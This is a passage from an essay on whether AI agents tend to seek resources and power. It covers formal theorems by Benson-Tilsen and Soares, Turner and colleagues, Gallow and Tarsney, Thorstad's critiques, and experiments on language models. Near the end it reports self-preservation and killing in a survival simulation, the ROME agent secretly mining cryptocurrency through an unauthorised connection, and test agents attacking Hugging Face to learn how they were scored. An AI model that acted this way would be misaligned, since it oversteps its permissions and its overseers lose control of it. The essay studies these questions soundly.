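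An agent that tried to take a region's resources would have to deal with whoever lived there. The model includes other agents only as part of each region's fixed rules, so it assumes that the agent can predict exactly how they will respond. If the attempt in the example carried a risk of losing everything, the agent would give it up once that risk reached about 17 per cent. Owners who can fight or bargain change the calculation further, as the zinc miners and the jungle economy showed.

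The last assumption is that the agent finds the best of all feasible strategies, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say makes it more or less omniscient. They argue that a powerful enough approximate maximiser would still strip the region of resources if it could work out how, but the model can't show when a limited agent would become able to do this.

The agent is also outside its universe, with no body or program in any region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only by stipulating that it has no useful actions in certain states, and better hardware only by letting it act more often. They call these devices "somewhat ad hoc". This is a serious gap for Omohundro's purposes, because an agent that is not part of the universe can't redesign itself. The model therefore formalises his drive to acquire resources but not the self-improvement that was supposed to produce it.

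### Thorstad's five challenges

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether theorems like this one support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He raises five challenges and argues that this model faces all of them.

Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting, which means proving something other than the premise on which the argument for catastrophe depends. That premise is that a wide range of agents would pursue resources so far that people permanently lose control of their future. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will accept certain tradeoffs between regions. Thorstad replies that most decision-makers should sometimes move resources from one place to another, and that it is unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. The objection succeeds, since proving that an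 agent will take one non-null action falls far short of proving that it will disempower people. The theorem does better on the narrower question of when an agent that could use more resources will take them, because it establishes what the agent will do and under what conditions.

The "wise fool" problem is that theorists often make an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but give it a very crude way of valuing things. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent could adopt any of the ways philosophers have found to resist bad tradeoffs, such as giving priority to whoever is worst off. This is fair criticism of the Bit Universe, whose agent only counts 1s. It applies less to the theorem, which lets the agent's utility function for each region be as subtle as anyone likes, though the requirement to add the regions' utilities together is crude.

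Thorstad's third challenge, designer neutrality, is that a theorem may leave out the people who build the agent. In the Bit Universe, designers could give the human region, h, a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it. The model does not address this objection, because it takes the utility function as given. But a large weight helps people only if it is attached to something they want. The agent that turned 1010 into 1111 did so even though it gave the human region three times the weight of its neighbour.

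A threat is durable, in Thorstad's terms, if no simple technical measure removes it. He suggests several measures that might work here, including bounded utility and aversion to risk. One is to have the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². If γ is 0.9 for stripping the second region and 1 for leaving it alone, then

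Stripping, weighted by γ: 0.9 × 12.04 = 10.84

Stripping, weighted by γ²: 0.81 × 12.04 = 9.75

The agent strips the region under the first rule and leaves it alone under the second. However, both rules depend on the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale. Subtracting 20 from every utility would not change what an ordinary maximiser does, but leaving the region alone would then score −10 and stripping it −6.45 under the γ² rule, so the agent would strip it. Thorstad's other version, in which the agent ignores any act whose γ is too low, avoids this problem, but an agent could still get round the threshold by taking the region in many small steps that each look harmless.

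The theorem can't settle whether such measures would work in practice, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe only what happens by default. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the model in November 2015, designers could avoid the danger by putting human values into the utility function or by building agents that break the model's assumptions. Thorstad's measures are of these two kinds, and he and MIRI disagree mainly about how difficult they would be to carry out.

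The fifth challenge is that the agent in the theorem is amoral. It either doesn't care about the region or has only limited concern for it, which it will trade away. It can't have a rule against stealing, because its utility depends on how regions end up and not on how it got its resources. Thorstad argues against assuming that advanced systems will be like this, since existing ones already reproduce many human moral judgements. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a later version of the argument that leaves out this formal model, he describes asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

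GPT-4o evidently didn't treat the stated goal as the only thing that mattered, so a Δ of zero would describe its answers poorly. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real opportunity. The theorem also requires only that Δ be smaller than the gain, and a system with sound moral views might still give them too little weight when the gain was very large.

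### A more general argument

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the best reply to Thorstad. Tarsney agrees that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume too much about the environment, and he drops their separate regions and special rules for resources. His proofs still assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function can be defined over any outcomes and needn't be a sum over regions.

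Tarsney compares two positions by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. Suppose the stronger position lets the agent bring about every lottery available from the weaker one, and also shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can then improve on its favourite lottery from the weaker position by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. So it strictly prefers the stronger position, and will accept a small enough sacrifice or risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may come close to giving an agent this advantage, though he admits that this picture is heavily idealised.

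The result gives premise 3 of the acquisition argument a firmer basis than free disposal does, but it doesn't answer all of Thorstad's challenges. Tarsney does not argue that real systems will have dangerous goals, and he allows that an agent might dislike seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. In his example, a group ordering pizza is so deferential that any member could choose the toppings for everyone, so each has complete power over the order without having taken it from anyone else.

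Taking resources from a particular place also differs from simply having more of them. Once the agent in the example has stripped the second region, it can no longer leave that region untouched. Tarsney's result doesn't apply, because the agent has lost an option it had before. An agent that valued the untouched region highly enough would be worse off with 145 units than with 100.

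## Do most goals favour gathering resources?

The chess robot, the paperclip agent and the parcel agent are hand-picked examples, and even they differ a great deal in how strongly they seek resources. Premise 5 of the acquisition argument is that more resources would help with most of the goals an agent might have, and that this help would outweigh the downsides of getting them. Omohundro supported this with cases such as chess, theorem proving and world peace. But a list of cases can't show what is true of most goals unless we know how to count the goals that aren't on it.

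### How to count goals

There are infinitely many possible goals, so we can't find out what most of them favour by counting. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that if two actions have different expected consequences, then for each action, infinitely many sets of desires make it the more rational choice. This includes the choice between gathering resources and burning them. To say which group of goals is larger, we need a measure, which is a rule that gives every group a weight, as a probability distribution does. "Most goals" then means a group with more than half the total weight.

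The share of goals that favour gathering resources can depend on how we weight the goals. Suppose a machine will end up either switched off or running in a red, green or blue room. If we list two outcomes, "off" and "on", and assume that a random goal is equally likely to favour either, half of all goals favour staying on. If we list the three rooms separately and assume that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, three quarters of goals favour staying on, even though the machine is the same. We could also weight each goal by how likely developers are to produce a system with that goal, but then the answer would depend on facts about developers and training.

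Most formal work on the question treats a system's goal as unknown and models it as a random draw that favours no outcome over any other. This may seem fair if, as the orthogonality thesis holds, a system's intelligence reveals nothing about its goals. But the draw represents our uncertainty, and it may be a poor description of how AI systems acquire goals.

### One final state or three

The best-known argument of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which a major machine learning conference published in 2021. Rohin Shah, one of its co-authors, had objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. The paper examines how an agent would behave under most utility functions, a question his objection leaves open.

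Its setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's action at each step determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number, and the reward at each step counts γ times as much as the reward at the step before. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

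Suppose the agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it enters a final state that it can never leave, such as being switched off. If it goes right, it can choose between three other final states. An agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run will head for the final state with the highest reward. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent goes right three times in four.

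Turner and colleagues reach this kind of result without assuming a particular probability distribution. Some goals favour going left, such as one that gives the left state a reward of 10 and the others 3, 2 and 1. Swapping the rewards of the left state and one state on the right turns any such goal into one that favours going right. Different left-favouring goals become different right-favouring ones, so goals that favour the left can't be in the majority. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states, 6 favour the left and 18 the right.

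The general theorem is weaker than "three times in four". It guarantees only that, among all the ways of arranging any set of rewards across the states, at least as many favour the larger set of final states as favour the smaller. Most arrangements can be ties. If three of the four states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, going right is strictly better in only one of the four arrangements, and both directions are equally good in the other three.

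The agent's time horizon matters too. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the chance that going right is optimal at this fork is

0.5 + 0.25 × γ

An agent with γ close to 1 goes right almost 75 per cent of the time, and one with γ at 0.5 does so 62.5 per cent of the time. An agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to go either way, because it compares the left state with the junction and ignores the states beyond the junction.

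The result applies most directly to being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state and stays there, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal, in the long run, to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring. The result covers only where an agent ends up, so a robot might well pause in the middle of a room but would be unlikely to stay there for ever.

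### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's power in a state s is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well it could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. With the same random rewards between 0 and 1, a final state has a power of 1/2. For an agent with γ very close to 1, a junction that leads to n final states has a power of n/(n + 1), or 3/4 for three states and about 0.99 for a hundred.

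Having more resources usually lets an agent reach more outcomes. If a chess robot can freely discard electricity it doesn't need, then with more electricity it can still reach every outcome it could before, and perhaps some new ones. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. They say this is an extrapolation, and their theorems don't refer to resources.

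The link can fail for several reasons. Gathering resources often rules out other outcomes, since a robot that spends this year mining can't also win this year's tournament. The theorem applies where the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, and few real choices between working and stockpiling meet that condition. Even where one position clearly has more power, going there may waste time. In a small example in the paper, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the move to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of random goals and is a detour for most of the others.

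Extra options can also be worth very little. Going from 100 final states to 1,000 raises the average value of the best one from 0.990 to 0.999. If trying to reach the larger set might leave the agent with nothing, an agent with these average values would accept a risk of at most 0.9 per cent. This makes it nearly as cautious as an agent designed with a satiable goal. The caution comes from the assumption that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a hundred options almost always include an excellent one. If rare outcomes could be worth thousands of times as much as ordinary ones, extra options would remain valuable as the set grew much larger. The symmetry argument favours the larger set in both cases, but it doesn't determine how much an agent would give up or risk to reach it.

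An agent also has to know how to use its options. In another of the paper's examples, one junction leads to two easy-to-find final states. A second leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of a number that has ten billion zeros. By the main definition, an agent has more power at the second junction, but any agent that has to learn by trial and error can do more from the first. Turner and colleagues therefore offer an alternative definition based on the best policy the agent actually knows. Under that definition, equipment that the chess robot can't operate adds nothing to its power.

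Turner and his co-authors caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, because trained systems are rarely optimal and can rarely observe their whole environment. A later version of the paper adds a footnote about a further assumption, that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals. This is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but false in other cases. Rewards change a system during training, and the resulting system may pursue something else. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He and Prasad Tadepalli, one of his co-authors, went on to study a wider class of decision procedures that training can point at many different targets, whether or not they choose optimally.

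### What random desires make rational

Gallow uses ordinary decision theory to address the question. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what it wants. He separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins together: that resources would be useful to Sia, and that it would be rational for Sia to pursue them. This is the distinction between premises 3 and 4 of the acquisition argument. As an example, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it.

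He calls a complete way for things to turn out a "world", and Sia's desires give each world a number. They count as random if three conditions hold:

- We expect Sia to value every world equally, at some number μ.
- For each world, values above μ are as likely as values equally far below it.
- Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values others.

Under these conditions, Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. So if the choice is between gathering resources and leaving them alone, with nothing left to decide afterwards, random desires favour gathering only half the time.

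This result covers only one-off choices, in which each action leads to fixed odds over worlds, so it is consistent with the idea that more options can't hurt. An agent that gathers resources usually decides later how to use them, and that later choice can make a random goal more likely to favour gathering. How much more likely depends partly on whether the description of a world includes the agent's actions as well as their results. Suppose a machine can settle for outcome A now, or first collect some fuel and then choose between A, B and C. If the description of an outcome leaves out how the machine got there, no goal favours skipping the fuel. Two thirds of random goals strictly favour collecting it, and the rest are indifferent. But if "A after collecting fuel" and "A without collecting fuel" are different worlds, skipping the fuel leads to one possible world and collecting it gives a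 choice of three, so a quarter of random goals favour skipping it. Gallow prefers the fuller descriptions because real agents may care about such differences. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculations to dismantle humanity.

Gallow does find three biases. When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, and desires that follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an action with many possible results is an average over those results, so it tends to be middling, while an action with one sure result is more often the best option (and more often the worst). The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias gives no general support to the acquisition drive, since seeking resources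 may well leave more to chance than not seeking them.

Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to more choices. If it is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, it passes up the first nine times in ten, because that prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' fork example, where three of the four possible plans begin by going right. Gallow argues that this bias isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, most random desires favour a first round of roulette, since more plans start that way. The bias needn't favour resources either. An agent offered a huge sum with a fixed use, or a small sum it could spend in ten ways, might well take the small one.

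Sia's remaining bias is towards keeping its present desires. If new desires would make it pick A, while its present ones leave it free to pick A or B, it keeps the present ones about two times in three. This is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

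These biases can conflict. A plan that removes humanity might give Sia more choices later but also be harder to predict. In a discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which effect would be stronger. A bias can also make an option more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

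The weakest part of the argument is the condition that worlds are independent. Under this condition, learning that Sia would love a world with a million paperclips gives us no information about how it would feel about a world with a million and one. Hardly any goal that a developer might write down meets this condition. Agents that count wins, paperclips or dollars give similar values to similar worlds, and they are the agents most likely to benefit from resources. Gallow agrees that his probability distribution over desires is the part to challenge, and asks his critics which distribution they would use instead. Any good answer must draw on facts about which goals AI systems tend to have, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't provide them.

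### When one position beats another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to assume less by dropping Gallow's requirement of independence. He calls a utility function random if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions: reshuffling the utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and complete indifference has probability zero. He then asks what holds for every distribution of this kind.

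Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two positions. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. Which position is more powerful depends on the lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from each, and Tarsney compares four definitions of "more powerful".

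| The more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, and small shifts from each in every direction | Absolute |
| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

The result for relabelled lotteries is surprising because a position can offer more options without attracting more agents. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, the first with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up and those with the reverse preference go down, so agents with random preferences divide equally. Adding the second lottery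 doesn't change this split, because it appeals only to agents that would go down anyway.

Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may come close to absolute convergence. This is an inference about real resources, not part of the proof, and he finds it more tenuous than the links to survival and information. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever it would have got by being destroyed. But in most real choices, each option rules out something that another would have allowed.

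When positions aren't nested like this, there may be no fact about which one most goals favour. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
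| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A distribution can meet all of Tarsney's conditions and consist almost entirely of either kind. He proves that, as a result, no ranking of all positions by power can predict which way random agents will lean for every such distribution. Likewise, if the chess robot had to choose between guards for its present computer and a risky share in a chip factory, we would need to know more about its goal before we could say which would make it more powerful in the sense that matters to it.

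The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and power that comes close is nearly as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it still depends on what it already has. If its present prospects are worth half as much as its best outcome, and failure is worth nothing, it would accept any risk below 50 per cent. The parcel agent with 100 units would accept only a risk below 0.1 per cent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-total power than about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and nobody can hope for much.

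Tarsney and Gallow disagree about how interesting such results are. Gallow points out that if power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, just as free birthday candles are never bad to have. Tarsney answers that his theorems also show that agents would give up something, or take some risk, to get power. He admits that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, in which case nothing would be absolutely convergent. But he thinks that if we know nothing about the agent's goals, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so there could still be a tendency in favour of power. He leaves a full analysis of such preferences to later work.

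### From gathering resources to disempowering people

Thorstad, in his 2026 paper, asks whether any of this supports the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as resources, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
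- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds in his case. He pursues money by working for a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Fear of an AI takeover depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he argues that the leading defences of that claim establish much less.

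The usual informal defence is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems will seek power without limit. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if systems care far too little about disempowering people, or have some other aim strong enough to outweigh that concern. He grants that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer and smaller in systems trained on most of human knowledge, since any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be wrong. This offers some reassurance about systems misunderstanding instructions, but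 less about their motives, because a system could know what people want and still want something else.

Among the formal arguments, Thorstad mainly criticises the work of Turner and colleagues. He objects partly that, as with the theorem about regions, they prove something other than the claim the argument for catastrophe depends on. He argues that avoiding shutdown matters most once a system is already trying to disempower people, and that gaining power in their sense is compatible with benevolent goals, since it would also help an agent save the whales.

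His strongest objection is to how they count states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three final states on the right, nine of the twelve states where the agent could settle are in Dreamland, and three quarters of random goals now favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers can solve the problem by adding more states to Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard all nine states as much the same, the number of states was a poor guide to begin with, and the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

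The second answer is surely right, though the original argument keeps some force. More electricity lets the chess robot win more games, and it would matter for many useful goals in a way that the difference between one sheep and another would not. But this point relies on a view about which goals are likely, and the symmetry argument was supposed to work without one.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by reshuffling its goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of reshufflings that favour crime. But this doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't pick his values by shuffling, and an AI system's training doesn't either. Turner and colleagues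 partly concede the point, noting that some reshufflings may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Thorstad considers Catastrophic Goal Pursuit a strong claim that needs an equally strong argument. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, but he remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. There could be danger even if most goals didn't favour unlimited gathering. If each of 100 separately trained systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of acquiring a goal like the paperclip agent's, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. But the 1 per cent figure is invented, and a real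 one would have to come from evidence about what training produces.

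## Does the model describe actual AI systems?

Researchers can now compare Omohundro's model with the behaviour of many trained AI systems. If the model fits, these systems' choices should match a stable utility function. They should gather more resources than their task requires when the extra resources would help, and gather less as the drawbacks of doing so grow.

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which first learn to predict human-written text and then go through further training, often with rewards for completing tasks. A language model might therefore acquire resources because people do so in the text it learned from, because its instructions suggested it, or because training happened to reward doing so and it became a habit. An agent of the kind Omohundro describes would stop once the resource no longer served its goal, but a model acting from imitation or habit might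 continue.

### Do their choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The language models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because answers sometimes varied. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain how often a language model chose each option. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates, and

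P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y has an average of 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 73 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' preferences over a fixed set of outcomes, then tested them on comparisons they hadn't used to calculate them. If they had decided afterwards what the utilities were about, a good fit would have meant little, because some utility function fits any behaviour. The fit improved as the models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle a quarter of the time.

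Larger language models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the models' stated preferences have a structure, but weaker evidence for Omohundro's explanation of it, because the gains came from developers training larger models, and none of the models found and repaired its own vulnerabilities. The trend better fits his later argument that designers build consistent systems because consistency is useful.

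The forced choice also hides the gaps that Thornley described. On some difficult pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and show that the utilities then fit better. But a system with a gap, which neither prefers one outcome nor is indifferent, would also have had to pick a letter. Adding a dollar to one option, as in the example of the egg and the wedding album, would help to distinguish indifference from a gap.

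It is also unclear whose preferences these are. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or put long software logs in front of them. But when they told a language model to answer as a particular politician, it produced that politician's preferences instead. The utilities it gave for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. Unlike Omohundro's agent, which has one utility function and defends it, the same network can therefore behave as if it had many, and a sentence in its instructions can select one.

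The results on time preference fit imitation of people particularly well. GPT-4o was asked to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. Its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The answers of more capable language models fit this curve more closely.

A hyperbolic discounter can change its mind just because time has passed. Suppose it divides a payment's value by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months, and compares $1,000 in 12 months with $1,300 in 18 months.

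Today: 1,000 / 2.2 = 455, and 1,300 / 2.8 = 464

A year from now: 1,000 / 1 = 1,000, and 1,300 / 1.6 = 813

It would pay a small fee today to switch to the later payment and another fee in a year to switch back. This is a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense, and if greater capability removed vulnerabilities, this one should shrink as models become more capable. However, each answer was about a choice made today, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would reverse its decision.

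### Do they value resources as means?

To test for instrumental preferences, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two results. Suppose working hard gives a 70 per cent chance of a promotion and coasting gives 20 per cent. If a promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0, an agent that cares only about the promotion should value hard work at 7 and coasting at 2. The utilities of larger language models fit this pattern more closely. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, with hard work making promotion less likely, the pattern disappeared. The utilities therefore reflect how the world usually works, which we would expect whether a model values hard work as a means or has absorbed people's approval of it.

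The researchers also scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. The language models' utilities were moderately correlated with power that didn't involve force. If agents seek power because they understand how useful it is, one might expect this correlation to be higher in more capable models, but it wasn't. Most of the more capable models assigned lower utility to outcomes that gave an AI more power involving force, though a few assigned higher utility to them. The lower utilities are compatible with Omohundro's model, since a goal can counteract a drive, and developers train language models to be harmless.

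None of these choices required the model to give up or risk anything. A language model that chooses $500,000 over $10 satisfies premise 3 of the acquisition argument, that more resources would help. But premise 4 is about what the model would give up or risk to get them, and these choices don't test that.

### Competing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control the agents in an adapted version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. Moving takes 2 units of energy and staying still takes 1. Food provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions gave the agents no goal, but told them that they could share energy or kill nearby agents and take theirs.

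In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The table shows how often each language model attacked under the ordinary instructions and when the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Language model | Ordinary instructions | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
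| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five others | 0% | 0% |

Killing the other agent would roughly double the attacker's remaining time, and the instructions mentioned no risk. An agent that valued only each extra step of life would satisfy the acquisition condition and attack every time. But Omohundro's argument starts from a goal, and these agents were given none, so they had only whatever goals they already had. The experiment therefore tests whether language models already care about survival, not whether some other goal would lead them to seek energy.

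Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's fall from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent as a sign that its aggression came from a genuine survival instinct, which the "game" sentence suppressed. Prompting is a simpler explanation. The sentence did not change the energy, the food or the consequences of attacking, so an agent that was calculating how to stay alive had no reason to change its behaviour. The instructions also suggested killing for energy to the agents, although replacing "attack and kill" with milder words made little difference in preliminary tests.

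The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each language model had six trials under each set of instructions. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

A second experiment did give the agents a goal, to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when poison lay in the way and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both cases.

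This looks like self-preservation, but it differs from the chess robot's, which is only a means to winning games. An agent that cared only about the treasure would gain nothing by stopping at the edge of the poison to survive, so it would cross if crossing gave it any chance of success. The agents that turned back either valued survival for its own sake or did what a person in a story would do. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human writing. It would also be hard to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour by a general survival instinct, because it attacked in half of the two-agent trials but walked into the poison every time.

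When food was plentiful, the language models' agents differed in how much they moved. Once GPT-4.1-mini's agents had abundant energy and their population had reached its limit of 60, they mostly stayed where they were, which resembles the behavior of an agent with a goal that can be satisfied. GPT-4o's agents kept exploring, although moving used twice as much energy as staying still. They might have been searching for more resources, or just had a habit of moving.

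A better test of Omohundro's model would vary the risk that an agent dies when it attacks another for energy. An agent that wanted to live as long as possible would expect about 20 more steps if it didn't attack and about 40 if it attacked and won, so it would attack only when the risk of dying was below 50 per cent. A language model that attacked equally often at 10 and 90 per cent would not be weighing the possible gain against the risk.

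### Mining that nobody requested

An incident during the training of ROME, an agent for programming and other computer tasks, looks more like the chess robot's burglary. In *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers describe how a firewall reported suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and their logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

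The developers call these acts "instrumental side effects" of training the agent to use tools. Mining turns computing power into money, but if ROME was trying to pass its programming tests, the money could help only if ROME received it, spent it and benefited before the episode ended. Nothing in the developers' account of the incident suggests that this was possible. If it wasn't, the acquisition condition implies that mining would have used up time without helping ROME pass the tests.

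Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation. ROME's training data included about a million software repositories and many records of people working at a command line, which could well contain mining programs and instructions for running them. An agent that tries many sequences of commands may sometimes produce one that runs a mining program.

Another possibility is that training rewarded mining by accident. *Let It Flow* warns that badly written tests can reward an agent for incorrect work, so an episode that included mining might have earned a reward anyway, which would have made mining more likely. But the firewall alerts came and went with no clear pattern over time, and one would expect them to become more frequent if training were steadily strengthening the behaviour.

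The incident shows that a trained agent can take resources nobody offered it, but not that the agent took them to serve a goal. To judge that, it would help to know whether episodes with mining earned higher rewards than similar ones without it, and whether the agent stopped mining when the proceeds were useless to it.

The motive is clearer in a later case. After agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test scored their work. This is close to Omohundro's account of how a harmless-looking goal can lead to a break-in. However, the agents were after information, and a passing score is a goal that can be fully satisfied. Their behaviour supports the claim that agents will pursue useful means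 without permission, but not the claim that they will keep gathering resources after they succeed.

### Who decides on the next version?

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, but they mostly follow people's instructions, whereas Omohundro's agent chooses its own upgrades.

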